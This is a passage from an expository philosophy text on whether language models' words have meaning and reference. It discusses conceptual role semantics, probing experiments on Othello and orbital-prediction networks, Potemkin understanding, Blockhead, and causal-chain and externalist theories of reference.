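V's connections determine which concept it is, so nobody has to label or define it. If V connected oaks and birches to leaves and roots, it would be the concept "tree". If its connections matched those of our concept "vehicle" except for a missing connection to bicycles, it would be a similar concept.

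For logical words the list can be short and exact. According to Harman (1987), in *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics*, a concept C means "and" if it joins two thoughts, P and Q, into a third thought, C(P, Q), and the thinker finds these implications immediate and obvious:

P, Q ⇒ C(P, Q)

C(P, Q) ⇒ P

C(P, Q) ⇒ Q

Harman means that someone who accepts the left side and considers the right side is strongly disposed to accept the right side too. Most words can't be explained this neatly. Physics students learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together by solving problems with them, and Block points out that no one can define these terms without using others from the same group.

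Harman assigns roles to concepts rather than to whole thoughts. You have probably never wondered whether you have bathed in Coca-Cola, so that thought has no regular role in your thinking. It still has content because its concepts have regular roles in other thoughts.

### Piantadosi and Hill's case for language models

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, applied this theory to language models in reply to Bender and Koller's octopus argument, which they took to assume that reference determines meaning. Their main counterexample is the postage stamp. Everyone can picture a typical one, but a country could make its stamps of clear glass, or make them larger than a house for very large packages. People can recognize these as stamps, even though nobody has considered every such case in advance, because a stamp is roughly something you pay for and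 attach to a letter to have it delivered. When credit cards became a way to pay, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

People used their concepts to write the text that models learn from, so the text carries evidence of how those concepts relate, just as the moon's movements carry evidence of gravity. Piantadosi and Hill treat it as an empirical question how much of this structure a network can recover. They mention AlphaFold, a network that learned to predict the shapes of single proteins. It often arranges a protein correctly around a zinc ion, although it has never encountered one.

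On this view, the octopus has part of the concept "coconut" but lacks the part about what coconuts look like. Piantadosi and Hill compare it to people who did not know that water is H₂O, for whom "water" already had a meaning that chemistry later enriched. The two regard reference as one optional part of a word's role, which matters for some concepts and not for others. But the comparison with water overstates what the octopus has, because people who knew no chemistry could still drink water and point to it, while the octopus cannot pick out any of the things that people on the islands talk about.

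Anyone who uses this theory to argue that language models understand also has to examine the models' internal states. If meaning consists in relations among those states, a model's design and training data cannot show whether it has any. In 2022 the evidence was mostly about similarity. Models that had learned only from text arranged color words much as people arrange colors, and their word vectors ordered things from small to big and from safe to dangerous. But *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that conceptual role semantics traditionally requires sensitivity to inference and to the way concepts combine. Knowing that a model places "cat" near "dog" does not tell us what it would conclude from "Felix is a cat". Søgaard also warns that similarity can mislead, because a model that has only learned to separate verbs from nouns may look very much like one that distinguishes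 processes from things.

Philosophers disagree even about "and", which should be the easiest case because it refers to nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye claim that a language model's "and" has no meaning. Harman's rules concern what a thinker accepts, and if models accept nothing, the rules do not apply to them. A functionalist would answer that accepting something is a matter of functional role, so we cannot assume that models never do it. Language processing researchers were also divided. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

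### The Othello network

Better evidence came from the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and trapped discs change color. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins et al., 2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game only as a list of squares, with no description of the board, the disc colors or the rules, and was trained to predict the next square.

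After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it had memorized games, the team trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

The researchers then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes with one extra layer were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network.

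The most important experiment altered the encoded board. In each of 1,000 positions, the team adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed for one square. If the network was using the encoded board, it should then predict the moves that were legal on the altered one. The team counted each illegal move it predicted and each legal move it missed as an error. Judged against the altered board, the original predictions averaged 2.68 errors and the new ones averaged 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, so the network could not have seen it in training. The network still applied the rules to these boards, and the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

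Changing one internal state therefore changed the outputs just as changing one disc changes the legal moves, which is the kind of evidence that conceptual role semantics requires. A follow-up by Nanda and colleagues, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), corrected the description of those states. Linear probes worked after all, with less than 10% error, if they were trained to distinguish "mine" from "yours" instead of "black" from "white". This fits the states' role better, because a move's legality depends on whose discs it would trap.

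Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with seven language models, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. They matched the internal states of one model to those of another without specifying in advance which states corresponded, and the best matches reached 99%. After training on 20 million games, every model predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Error rates were higher when the models had to predict two moves in a row, at 3% to 6% on random games and 22% to 37% on human championship games, which provided much less training data. Yuan and Søgaard see the results as a counterexample to Bender and Koller. The matching shows that different models arrive at a common structure, but Li and colleagues' alterations are better evidence that the structure works as a board.

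### Good predictions without the expected structure

A network can also predict almost perfectly and lack the structure that researchers expect. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around suns. Its predictions for new solar systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The astronomer Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses to them. Isaac Newton explained them with a law of gravitation:

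F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether their network was more like Kepler or Newton.

The researchers then gave the network a little further training on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. A network that already tracked masses and distances should learn this easily, but this one's predictions were poor. The researchers searched for the formula that best fit its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and found a different formula each time. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

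They found something similar in Othello. They trained networks on small sets of made-up labels that depended only on the board, then checked whether the networks gave the same label to different games that had led to the same board, and different labels to different boards. A perfect score on either measure is 1. A transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second, while one with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. When the team trained a network to write out the board, it often got squares wrong, but it had recovered enough of the board to predict moves, since the legal moves on its mistaken board frequently matched those on the real one.

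This result is compatible with the earlier one. Li and colleagues showed that their network used the encoded board to choose moves, and Vafa and colleagues showed that such networks do not use the board for new tasks. For a functionalist, that difference affects what the network's internal state represents. A human player uses the position to count discs, plan ahead and explain a loss, so the player's concept of the board has a richer role than a state that only helps to list legal moves. We might describe such a state more accurately as "where a disc can go".

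Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem that helps to explain such results. Let W be the state of the world, C the text so far and Y the next token, and suppose that a network stores only a code, X, for the state of the world. The lowest average prediction error, or loss, that it can reach is

L* = H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, X)

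The first term is the uncertainty about the next token that would remain even if the state of the world were known. The second is the information about the next token that the network loses by keeping only the code. This second term is zero exactly when the network merges no states whose differences affect the next token anywhere in its training text. The best possible predictor therefore has to keep every distinction that affects the next token, and does not need to keep any others. The theorem does not guarantee that ordinary training will find this predictor. An Othello network may have even less need to store a full board, because it has access to the whole list of moves at every step and can recompute whatever it needs.

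The planetary network also had a more ordinary problem. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), by Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, traced its failure to the way it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbors. It learned this only roughly, and its internal representation of a circular orbit was a fuzzy cloud. Without reliable distances, it could hardly compute a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The resulting network fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, and when they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it represented forces, as Newton did.

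These experiments support functionalists on one point. Two networks can both predict orbits well while their internal states play quite different roles, and conceptual role semantics therefore gives those states different contents. They also show that a network can find Newton's structure while learning by prediction, given a few changes in design. It is less clear how far this applies to large language models, which learn from descriptions of physics as well as from sequences of numbers.

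### Tiers of understanding and Potemkin understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use findings of this kind to link each of their three levels of understanding to a mechanism. Conceptual understanding depends on a "feature", a direction in the space of activations that responds to one thing in all its forms. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, and seemed to represent transit infrastructure. In another study, an "eye" feature responded to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and to computer code that draws eyes. Beckmann and Queloz ask whether a feature responds to its object across many descriptions, and whether it responds most strongly to that object alone. Following conceptual role semantics, they also require that the feature help cause the model's successful behavior concerning that object.

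At the second level, state-of-the-world understanding, a model links features to represent facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and updates them as things change. A model's representation of the Othello board belongs at this level. At the highest level, principled understanding, a compact circuit replaces many memorized facts. The best evidence for this is "grokking", which a researcher discovered after leaving a training run going during a vacation. The network had seemed to be only memorizing examples, but then it suddenly began to solve new ones. Networks usually become simpler inside when this happens, which is consistent with a general rule replacing the memorized examples.

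Beckmann and Queloz add that the more sophisticated mechanisms do not replace the cruder ones. That makes it risky to infer from one good answer how the model will do on the next question.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) tests whether models that can define a concept can also use it. An exam can test a person's grasp of a concept with a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. A student who can define a rhyme scheme, for example, can usually use it. If models go wrong in ways that people don't, the same questions may tell us little about what models understand. GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. Asked to fill in the missing word of such a poem, it chose one that didn't rhyme, then correctly said that it didn't. Across literary techniques, game theory and psychological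 biases, models usually defined a concept correctly but often failed to recognize examples of it, produce new ones or edit existing ones to fit it.

These results are evidence against treating a good definition as proof of understanding. They are weaker evidence against conceptual role semantics, which holds that giving a definition is only one of the connections that make up a concept. A model that can define "vehicle" but does not count a bus as one has only part of the role. Finding a feature for a concept also does not guarantee that the model will use it where it should.

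The models in that study and their error rates are now out of date, but newer models show a related gap. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) assigned a fruit to each point of a grid and gave models a list of the fruits along a random walk, such as "apple, lime, fig". The models then had to work out which fruit was two steps to the right of another. Earlier in 2026, Lepori and colleagues had found that models fail at this even when they form an internal map of the grid. When Matsutani and colleagues first gave the models worked examples from other grids, with the fruits in different places, nine models from seven families performed better.

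In the three models studied most closely, probes could tell which fruits were neighbors equally well with and without the examples, which means the examples did not improve the map. But erasing the map hurt performance more when the examples were there, so the models were relying on it more. On the functional view, these maps gained content when the models began to use them. A critic could reply that the map represented the grid all along and the models just didn't use it, and it is hard to see how further probing would settle this.

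### Holism and error

The oldest worry about conceptual role semantics is that no two systems share all their inferences. Suppose you infer from "tiger" to "dangerous" and a friend does not. If every inference helps to fix meaning, the two of you mean different things by "tiger", and anyone who changes one belief changes the meaning of every word connected with it. This view is called holism, and it makes agreement hard to explain. If only some inferences count, we need a way to pick them out. Philosophers used to pick the ones that hold by definition, but W. V. Quine cast doubt on whether we can separate these from ordinary beliefs.

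Block recommends asking how similar two meanings are, in many respects and to many degrees, instead of whether they are the same. Decision theory made a comparable change when it replaced belief and disbelief with degrees of belief. Other defenders tie a word's meaning to a core of inferences that explain the rest of its use. Block's proposal suits language models well because it lets us say that a model's concept of a tiger resembles ours in what follows from something being a tiger but differs in what tigers look like. However, Block calls his approach more a framework for a theory than a theory, and nobody has agreed on how to weigh the different respects against each other. People can therefore accept every experimental result and still disagree about whether the resemblance is close enough.

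Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that holism also makes it hard to explain how we understand new combinations of words. Someone might infer danger from "rattling snake" without inferring it from "rattling" or "snake" alone, so the phrase's role is not just the sum of its parts' roles. Block replies that a word's role can include what it does when combined with particular other words. This preserves the principle that the meanings of the parts determine the meaning of the whole, but each word's meaning must then cover an enormous number of combinations.

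Mistakes are harder for functional role theories to explain. Saul Kripke imagined someone who says that 68 + 57 = 5. This person may mean addition by "+" and have made a mistake, or may mean another function that agrees with addition for smaller numbers but gives 5 here. Similarly, GPT-4o might have had the concept of an ABAB rhyme and slipped when it wrote its poem, or it might have had a slightly different concept. Some functionalists distinguish the two cases by a speaker's dispositions to correct earlier answers. By that standard GPT-4o slipped, because it could tell that its own word did not rhyme. Critics answer that two speakers could share every disposition to correct themselves and still mean different functions. Block notes that every theory that tries to explain meaning in natural terms faces some form of this problem.

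### From roles to things in the world

Fodor also objected that inferences only lead from one representation to another. According to Block, he compared some versions of the theory to explaining what "Napoleon won at Waterloo" means by telling someone which library book contains the sentence. Following those directions leads only to more words, which is the same problem Harnad illustrated with his dictionary. Twin Earth raises a further problem, because two speakers' words can have all the same internal roles and still refer to different liquids.

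In the Othello network, for example, the relations among internal states cannot determine whether a given state is about the square C5 or the square E3. These squares are mirror images across the board's long diagonal, and swapping every square with its mirror image leaves the starting position and all the rules unchanged. The state's links to the tokens for C5 and E3 can determine which square it is about, but not whether it is about wooden boards, positions on a screen or an abstract pattern common to both.

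Functionalists have two main replies besides Piantadosi and Hill's. Block divides meaning into two factors. One is the role inside the head, and the other, perhaps a causal chain, supplies reference. Harman instead counts connections to the world as part of the role, so the role of "green" includes its connection with unripe fruit as well as with other thoughts. Both replies succeed by adding relations to things outside the system, so they concede Fodor's point about internal roles. On Block's view, a language model could have the internal factor and lack the external one. For Harman, a model trained only on text has the role of "green" only if text written by people who have seen fruit connects the model to fruit in the right way.

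### A machine that looks everything up

Block also invented the best-known example of intelligent behavior without intelligence. In 1981 he imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some length. It could talk as well as any person, but it only looks up the conversation so far in a table and prints the reply stored there. If good conversation were enough for meaning, Blockhead would mean what it says, which almost no one believes.

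Functionalists need not accept that Blockhead understands either, because it copies our behavior without copying the functional roles behind it. No part of the machine plays the role that the concept "vehicle" plays in a person. The word appears in countless entries, but each can be changed without affecting the others, whereas a change to a person's concept would show up in many conversations at once. Blockhead is therefore a problem for theories that base meaning on behavior alone.

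A critic can make the objection harder to answer by adding internal states to the table. For each total state of a person's mind and each input, the table then lists the next state and the output, so the machine passes through a series of states corresponding to the person's. A functionalist who assigns roles only to total states would have to say that this machine thinks. Harman can avoid this conclusion because he assigns roles to concepts, which recur as parts of many thoughts, and the table's entries have no such parts.

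Nobody could build Blockhead, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of just 100 tokens, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Real language models are therefore not lookup tables like Blockhead. But they do memorize some passages word for word, and a model reciting one may be doing much the same as Blockhead. The recitation can look exactly like an answer the model worked out, which is why Li and colleagues had to remove a quarter of all Othello games before they could rule out memorization.

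## Reference fixed by causal chains and communities

The relations among a system's internal states don't determine which things in the world those states are about. Many philosophers explain what a word refers to by its history. On their view, a speaker's word "Peano" refers to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano because other people's use of the name leads back to him, even if the speaker knows almost nothing about him. If so, a language model's words could refer to things despite its lack of contact with the world, depending on how the model acquired those words.

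### Names without descriptions

Until the 1970s, many philosophers thought that a name refers by means of a description. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell held versions of this view. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, states it roughly as follows. Each proper name N comes with an entity e and a description D that meet two conditions:

1. D applies only, or at least best, to e.
2. Competent users of N associate N with D.

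N then refers to e. Searle proposed a looser version in which each name has a cluster of descriptions. One person may think of Aristotle as Alexander's teacher and another as the author of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, and both refer to him. All these versions require speakers to know enough to single out the bearer of a name, a requirement Bender and Koller's octopus would fail.

Saul Kripke objected that people can refer to someone they know nothing true about. Koch imagines Martha, who has lived in isolation for years. She first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist, who tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. If Martha then asks whether Obama is still alive, her question is about Obama, even though the only thing she has heard about him is false.

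In Kripke's alternative account, parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, and the name passes from speaker to speaker in a chain. Someone at the far end can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman even if he has forgotten who first mentioned Feynman to him and could not tell Feynman from another physicist, Murray Gell-Mann. People first attach the name to its bearer, either by naming something in front of them (a "baptism") or by stipulating that the name belongs to whatever fits a description. Others then take the name over, and Kripke thought that each of them must "intend when he learns it to use it with the same reference". Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark does not meet this condition. Kripke acknowledged that his account was more of a sketch than a theory. He extended it to words such as "gold", which people might have introduced by pointing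 at samples and naming the substance that nearly all of the samples shared.

### Putnam's ants, twins and trees

Hilary Putnam reached similar conclusions from other examples. Ants that happen to trace a sentence about Peano in the sand have said nothing about him, because nothing connects their trail with him. In the Twin Earth example, "water" refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Mandelkern and Linzen support this by pointing out that a speaker on Earth can truly say that Twin Earth has no water, only XYZ, and a speaker there can truly say, in her own language, that Earth has no water, only H₂O. Beliefs about chemistry cannot explain the difference in reference, since the speakers have none. When chemists found the formula, they discovered something about the liquid that people had been calling "water" all along and did not change the word's meaning.

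Putnam's third example is about the many people who cannot tell elms from beeches and believe the same things about both. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she has said something false, so her word must already refer to beeches. A community needs some experts who can identify beeches, and everyone else can defer to them. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labor. A model trained only on text would have to rely on others in this way for every kind of thing it writes about.

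### From Peano to a chatbot's answer

Suppose a chatbot writes, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." The history of its word "Peano" might go like this:

1. Peano's family names him, and people who know him use the name.
2. Colleagues, students and historians pass the name on, in speech and in print.
3. Someone writes a web page that wrongly credits Peano with Gödel's proof.
4. Developers train a model on the page.
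5. A user asks who proved that arithmetic is incomplete, and the model's answer contains the name "Peano".

The first three links are ordinary human communication, but the fourth is disputed. It is certainly causal, because the model would hardly ever produce the name if people had not written about Peano. But an effect does not refer to its cause just by being an effect, as footprints do not refer to feet. The question is whether training passes on the reference of "Peano", as hearing the name from a friend does, or only its spelling and the words it tends to appear with.

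### What Mandelkern and Linzen's argument establishes

Mandelkern and Linzen respond to the argument that a model's words cannot refer because the model receives only strings of symbols, and the form of a string does not determine what it refers to. They answer that these strings have histories, and that a history can fix a word's reference even for someone who has no access to it. Luke, the friend who texts that Peano proved incompleteness, wrongly believes that his use of "Peano" leads back to whoever proved incompleteness, but the name still refers to Peano. Luke could also be wrong about what Peano's contemporaries called him. If they had known both Peano and Gödel as "Georg Kreisel", and the two men had got their present names later, Luke's word would still refer to Peano.

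This defeats the argument from form, but Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to prove that models' words refer. For their words to refer, models would also have to belong to our speech community in the relevant sense. Mandelkern and Linzen's evidence that they do is that models speak and interact in apparently ordinary ways, which makes them more like Luke than the ants. This evidence is weak, since the imaginary lookup table Blockhead would also interact in ordinary ways.

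Mandelkern and Linzen also discuss whether a speaker must intend to refer. On a demanding version of this condition, speakers must intend to refer to whoever fits their main beliefs. Luke is a counterexample, because he means to talk about whoever proved incompleteness but refers to Peano anyway. A weaker, more plausible condition is that speakers must implicitly intend to use the word as their community does. Young children seem to meet this condition, although they could not explain what a speech community is. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models also meet it, and warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

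They end with Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the outside is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Like Luke, he also says that Peano proved incompleteness. Most people would say that Izzy's "Peano" refers to Peano. This convincingly answers anyone who thinks isolation from the world rules out reference. The case helps less with intentions, because Izzy is a human who wants to get out, and we readily credit him with the intentions that are in doubt for a model.

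### Can training replace an intention?

Koch argues that the names models use refer even if models have no mental states. People usually say names automatically, without forming the intention Kripke describes, to follow earlier usage, each time. Once a speaker has learned a name, Koch argues, it is enough that she does not intend to use it differently, and a system without intentions trivially meets that condition. Learning the name takes more, since something must ensure that her later uses follow earlier speakers' usage. An intention does this in people, and training does it in models, because developers build models to apply words "in just the same way" as the texts they learn from. Someone could train a model to deviate from human usage, but developers do not do this.

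Koch thinks the result also holds for other causal theories. Gareth Evans pointed out that a name can change its reference without anyone intending it. "Madagascar", for example, once named part of the African mainland but came to refer to the island. For Evans, a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information that speakers associate with it. Koch suggests that in a model this information could be statistical data about the words that surround the name, and its main source would still be the name's bearer. He also extends the argument to words that people introduce using samples, such as "gold" and "tiger", and to social terms such as "money" and "point guard".

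Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, doubts that models use words in just the same way as people. Some training texts record a person apologizing, or describing a beach ball in plain view as red. A model without sight cannot describe the ball as the speaker did, and Koch does not credit models with the abilities that apologizing requires. But Koch's argument needs only the narrower claim that training preserves what "beach ball" refers to, which does not obviously require sight. Green's other objection is more serious. Suppose a woman uses the name "Barack Obama" several times and then says she did not intend to refer to anyone. We would doubt that she had referred to Obama, although she never intended to use the name in a deviant way. This suggests that even routine uses of a name involve an implicit intention to refer.

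Green nevertheless agrees that models' words have meaning, and offers what he considers a simpler argument, based on J. L. Austin's distinctions between kinds of speech act. Someone performs a *phatic* act by uttering words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. The act is also *locutionary* if she knows what the words mean, and *illocutionary* if she commits herself to them, as in an assertion. Someone who knows only that "mbwa" is a Swahili noun and "anabweka" a verb can perform a phatic act by saying "Mbwa anabweka." Her sentence still means that the dog barks, and it may be true. Dust that settled into the same shapes would contain no words, because grammar did not influence how it fell. Models are highly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their standard meanings.

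This argument covers words such as "every" and "might", which nobody introduced by naming a thing. But grammar alone cannot explain why "mbwa" refers to dogs, since the word would still be a noun if it referred to cats. The best explanation seems to be how Swahili speakers have used the word. Green therefore still has to explain what connects a model's output to that usage, which is what Koch tries to do.

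Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that any chain of naming reaches a model but thinks its outputs can still be true or false. In his view, training uses online posts only as data about sequences of words, much as a researcher might count occurrences of "and" in philosophy books without caring what Kant meant. The outputs get their meaning from the designers, who set out to build something that gives true answers. A thermostat that displays the temperature has no intentions either, but people designed it to state truths. Wheeler and his son are both named Samuel and share an email account, yet each automated bank message to "Samuel" refers to one of them because of arrangements made by the customers, programmers and employees.

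Part of Wheeler's evidence about training comes from ChatGPT's answers, which are a poor source on this point. According to those answers, ChatGPT's explanations repeat public documents and involve no inspection of its own workings. The comparison with counting is also misleading. How often Kant wrote "and" reveals little about his subject, but the words that typically follow "Peano" depend heavily on what people wanted to say about Peano. Wheeler also suggests that models treat names more or less as descriptions, as in Searle's old theory, and that view faces Kripke's objection. It implies that if most of a model's training text credited Peano with Gödel's work, the model's "Peano" would refer to Gödel.

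### Water and oxygen

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag argues against "naive externalism", the view that a word's history alone fixes its reference. He argues that history is not enough even when people use the word. Mandelkern and Linzen do not explicitly endorse naive externalism, but Ostertag thinks their optimism depends on it.

His argument starts from the premise that to explain why one thing happened and not another, we have to cite a difference between them. For example, paresis develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in some of them. If John had untreated syphilis and José and Maryan did not, that explains why John developed paresis and they did not. Similarly, "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ because only H₂O plays a part in the history of our word. But that history doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because oxygen was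 also present whenever people named or talked about a sample of water.

One could answer that we defer to chemists, who apply "water" to pure H₂O and never to pure oxygen. Ostertag replies that chemists also call drinking water "water", though it is not pure. Even in the laboratory, what they count as water varies with the task. Almost any water will do for a warm bath, but some experiments depend on the exact mix of isotopes. Ordinary speakers would have to defer to the right uses, and he does not see how history alone could select them.

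An externalist can accept all this and still argue that models' words refer. The puzzle about oxygen concerns how people's word "water" first came to refer to H₂O. In Kripke's story about gold, the people who introduce the word have a *substance* in mind, so their thoughts help determine what it names. They settle this long before any text reaches a model, which only has to inherit the reference. Ostertag's other objection is therefore more important. Kripke requires an intention from each new user of a name, so the thoughts of its first users are not enough. Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if models can have such intentions, or if reference does not require deference, but he has doubts about both.

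### An internalist reply

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject externalism as a general theory of meaning because it suits only a narrow class of words. A chain of uses may lead from "Peano" to a man, but it is unclear what a chain from "democracy" or "love" would lead to. The word "here" depends on the speaker's location, and a chatbot has no obvious location. Externalists can grant most of this. To refute the claim that none of a model's words refer, they need only show that some do, and names and words for natural kinds make up a useful part of the language. The objection is still a good reason to specify which words an externalist claim covers.

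Following P. F. Strawson, Baggio and Murphy also hold that people refer by using words, and that words themselves never refer. In their view, the ants' trail and Luke's message give a reader the same kind of data, and the difference is that the reader suspects Luke meant something. They ask how we know that a virus on the phone did not produce the message. An externalist can answer that we may not know, but that it matters whether Luke or a virus produced it. If a virus produced the text at random, a reader who thinks Luke made a claim about Peano is mistaken because of where the text came from, not because of anything in the reader's mind.

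Their most interesting example is a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that accidentally spell English sentences. They think such a model would obviously have no philosophical significance, however fluent it became. Externalists can agree that its "Peano" refers to no one, since no ant trail has a history that leads to Peano. If one model learned from Wikipedia and another from accidental trails with the same letters, the two could end up with identical weights, yet only the first model's words would refer. A critic of externalism may find that hard to believe, but externalists reach the same verdict about the twins' use of "water".

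Baggio and Murphy still want to be able to check chatbots' claims. If a chatbot writes that Peano taught in Bologna, they want to call the sentence false, and not just false as a reader interprets it. They suggest that the sentence can be *about* Peano even if neither the model nor its words refer to him. This concedes a good deal to externalists, who have most of what reference was supposed to provide if the sentence is about Peano and facts about his career make it false.

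### The argument from missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reach the most sweeping negative conclusion. Their argument has two premises:

1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models lack these attitudes.

It follows that models' outputs are meaningless. A variation on the case of Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window", is meant to support the first premise. Suppose she thinks the thing in the window is an animal, but it is a piece of sports equipment, as everyone else can see. Her listeners naturally assume that she means the equipment. Even so, most people would judge that she has said something false, so her intention counts for more than the obvious interpretation. An intention is also needed for words that are unambiguous within one dialect, such as "boot", which means footwear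 in Canada but can also mean the trunk of a car in Britain.

Mandelkern and Linzen doubt that we need intentions to resolve ambiguity. If a model writes "Kim won't eat the kiwi", the neighboring sentences usually show whether "kiwi" means the fruit or the bird. If they don't, we can check whether the model gives a high probability to the names of other birds. We can also examine the model's internal states. Researchers found that in BERT, an earlier language model from Google, the vectors for an ambiguous word form separate clusters for its different senses. Sita's case is harder because the context favors the wrong reading, but internal evidence could help even with a model in her position. If a state that responds to flying mammals caused the model to write "bat", we would have a reason to say that it wrote about an animal, whatever its readers assumed.

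The second premise concerns implicit intentions, which do not require consciousness or any theory of language. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, Sita implicitly intends to talk about the animal if her concept of that animal explains why she says "bat". They argue that models have nothing similar, for several reasons. Tokens often do not match meaningful units of language. The token for "bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about animals or cricket. The same type of network can process proteins or the brain activity of a fish, so a model cannot detect that its numbers stand for words. Finally, training rewards only token prediction.

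Some of these reasons are weak. Letters do not match units of meaning either, yet people read them without difficulty. The point about "bat" holds for older systems, which kept a single vector for each word, as Grindrod explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024). In a transformer, it holds only at the start of processing. As for fish, no neuron carries a label identifying its signals as language.

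The definition of an implicit intention makes the second premise partly empirical. If such an intention is an internal representation that explains an output, then probes and interventions are relevant to whether models have any. The state that made Claude 3 Sonnet bring up the Golden Gate Bridge is at least a candidate. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reply that a set of vectors, like a set of marks, is open to endless interpretations. But so are patterns of firing in a brain, considered alone. In both cases something else has to favor one interpretation, and externalists say that history can. The argument from missing intentions therefore cannot just assume that a model's states are about nothing.

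### Language without minds

One could also reject the first premise. Grindrod distinguishes theories of how mental states get their content from theories of how words do. He doubts that models are sources of mental content, but thinks it a mistake to infer that their outputs are meaningless. New users of a language depend on the meanings its words already have. A model's words could also get their meaning from an existing language, without the model having thoughts that give them meaning. Similarly, people can use "beech" meaningfully even if they cannot recognize a beech. This view leaves open what it takes to use a language instead of merely reproducing its sounds, as a parrot does. Grindrod addresses that question with Evans's account of naming practices and a theory based on selection history, another external factor that may help to fix meaning.

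Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend a stronger externalism in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They think theories of reference mention intentions largely because philosophers built them for human speakers. Their method is to remove such human peculiarities and keep the more general pattern beneath. According to one principle they reach in this way, a system can denote whatever is the dominant causal source of a set of information that it received in training. No intention is required. (In later work, Cappelen and Dever argue that models have beliefs and intentions after all.)

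Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise a problem about shared names. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If the boxer Muhammad Ali is the dominant source of what a model has learned about the name, then a bank's chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. The natural reply is that the chatbot got this use of the name from the customer's record during the conversation, as in Wheeler's example of the two Samuels. That seems right, but it means that training cannot be the only history that determines what a name refers to.

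Their deeper worry is that causal connections are everywhere, and most effects don't represent anything. Cappelen and Dever must therefore say which causal connections determine reference, and they cannot appeal to intentions. Kripke's condition, whatever its faults, does distinguish passing on a name from reusing it for something else, such as an aardvark.

### Names that no one has used before

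Every chain so far has begun with people, but Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, found a case where no such chain seems available. They first defend "bibliotechnism", the view that a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a photocopier and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the name on the accidental copies still refers to Shakespeare, because its meaning is derived from a page that someone wrote.

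A model mostly writes new sentences, so the comparison has to be extended to cover them. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that replaces the names in human sentences and produces "Plato was born in 1564". The sentence is false but meaningful, because the name and the rest of the sentence both come from meaningful text and the program preserves grammatical structure. Preserving grammar is not always enough, because a grammatical sentence can be nonsense. Language models preserve intelligibility, which is more demanding. They produce text that people can understand when they learn from such text, and they would produce gibberish if they learned from gibberish.

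Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model's outputs do not depend on intelligibility, because it would learn the same weights from "English*", a language with the same sentences as English but wildly different meanings. But speakers of English* would find both their own texts and the model's outputs intelligible, so the example changes what the texts mean, not whether anyone can understand them. To an externalist, the two models are another case like Twin Earth, in which internally identical twins mean different things by the same words.

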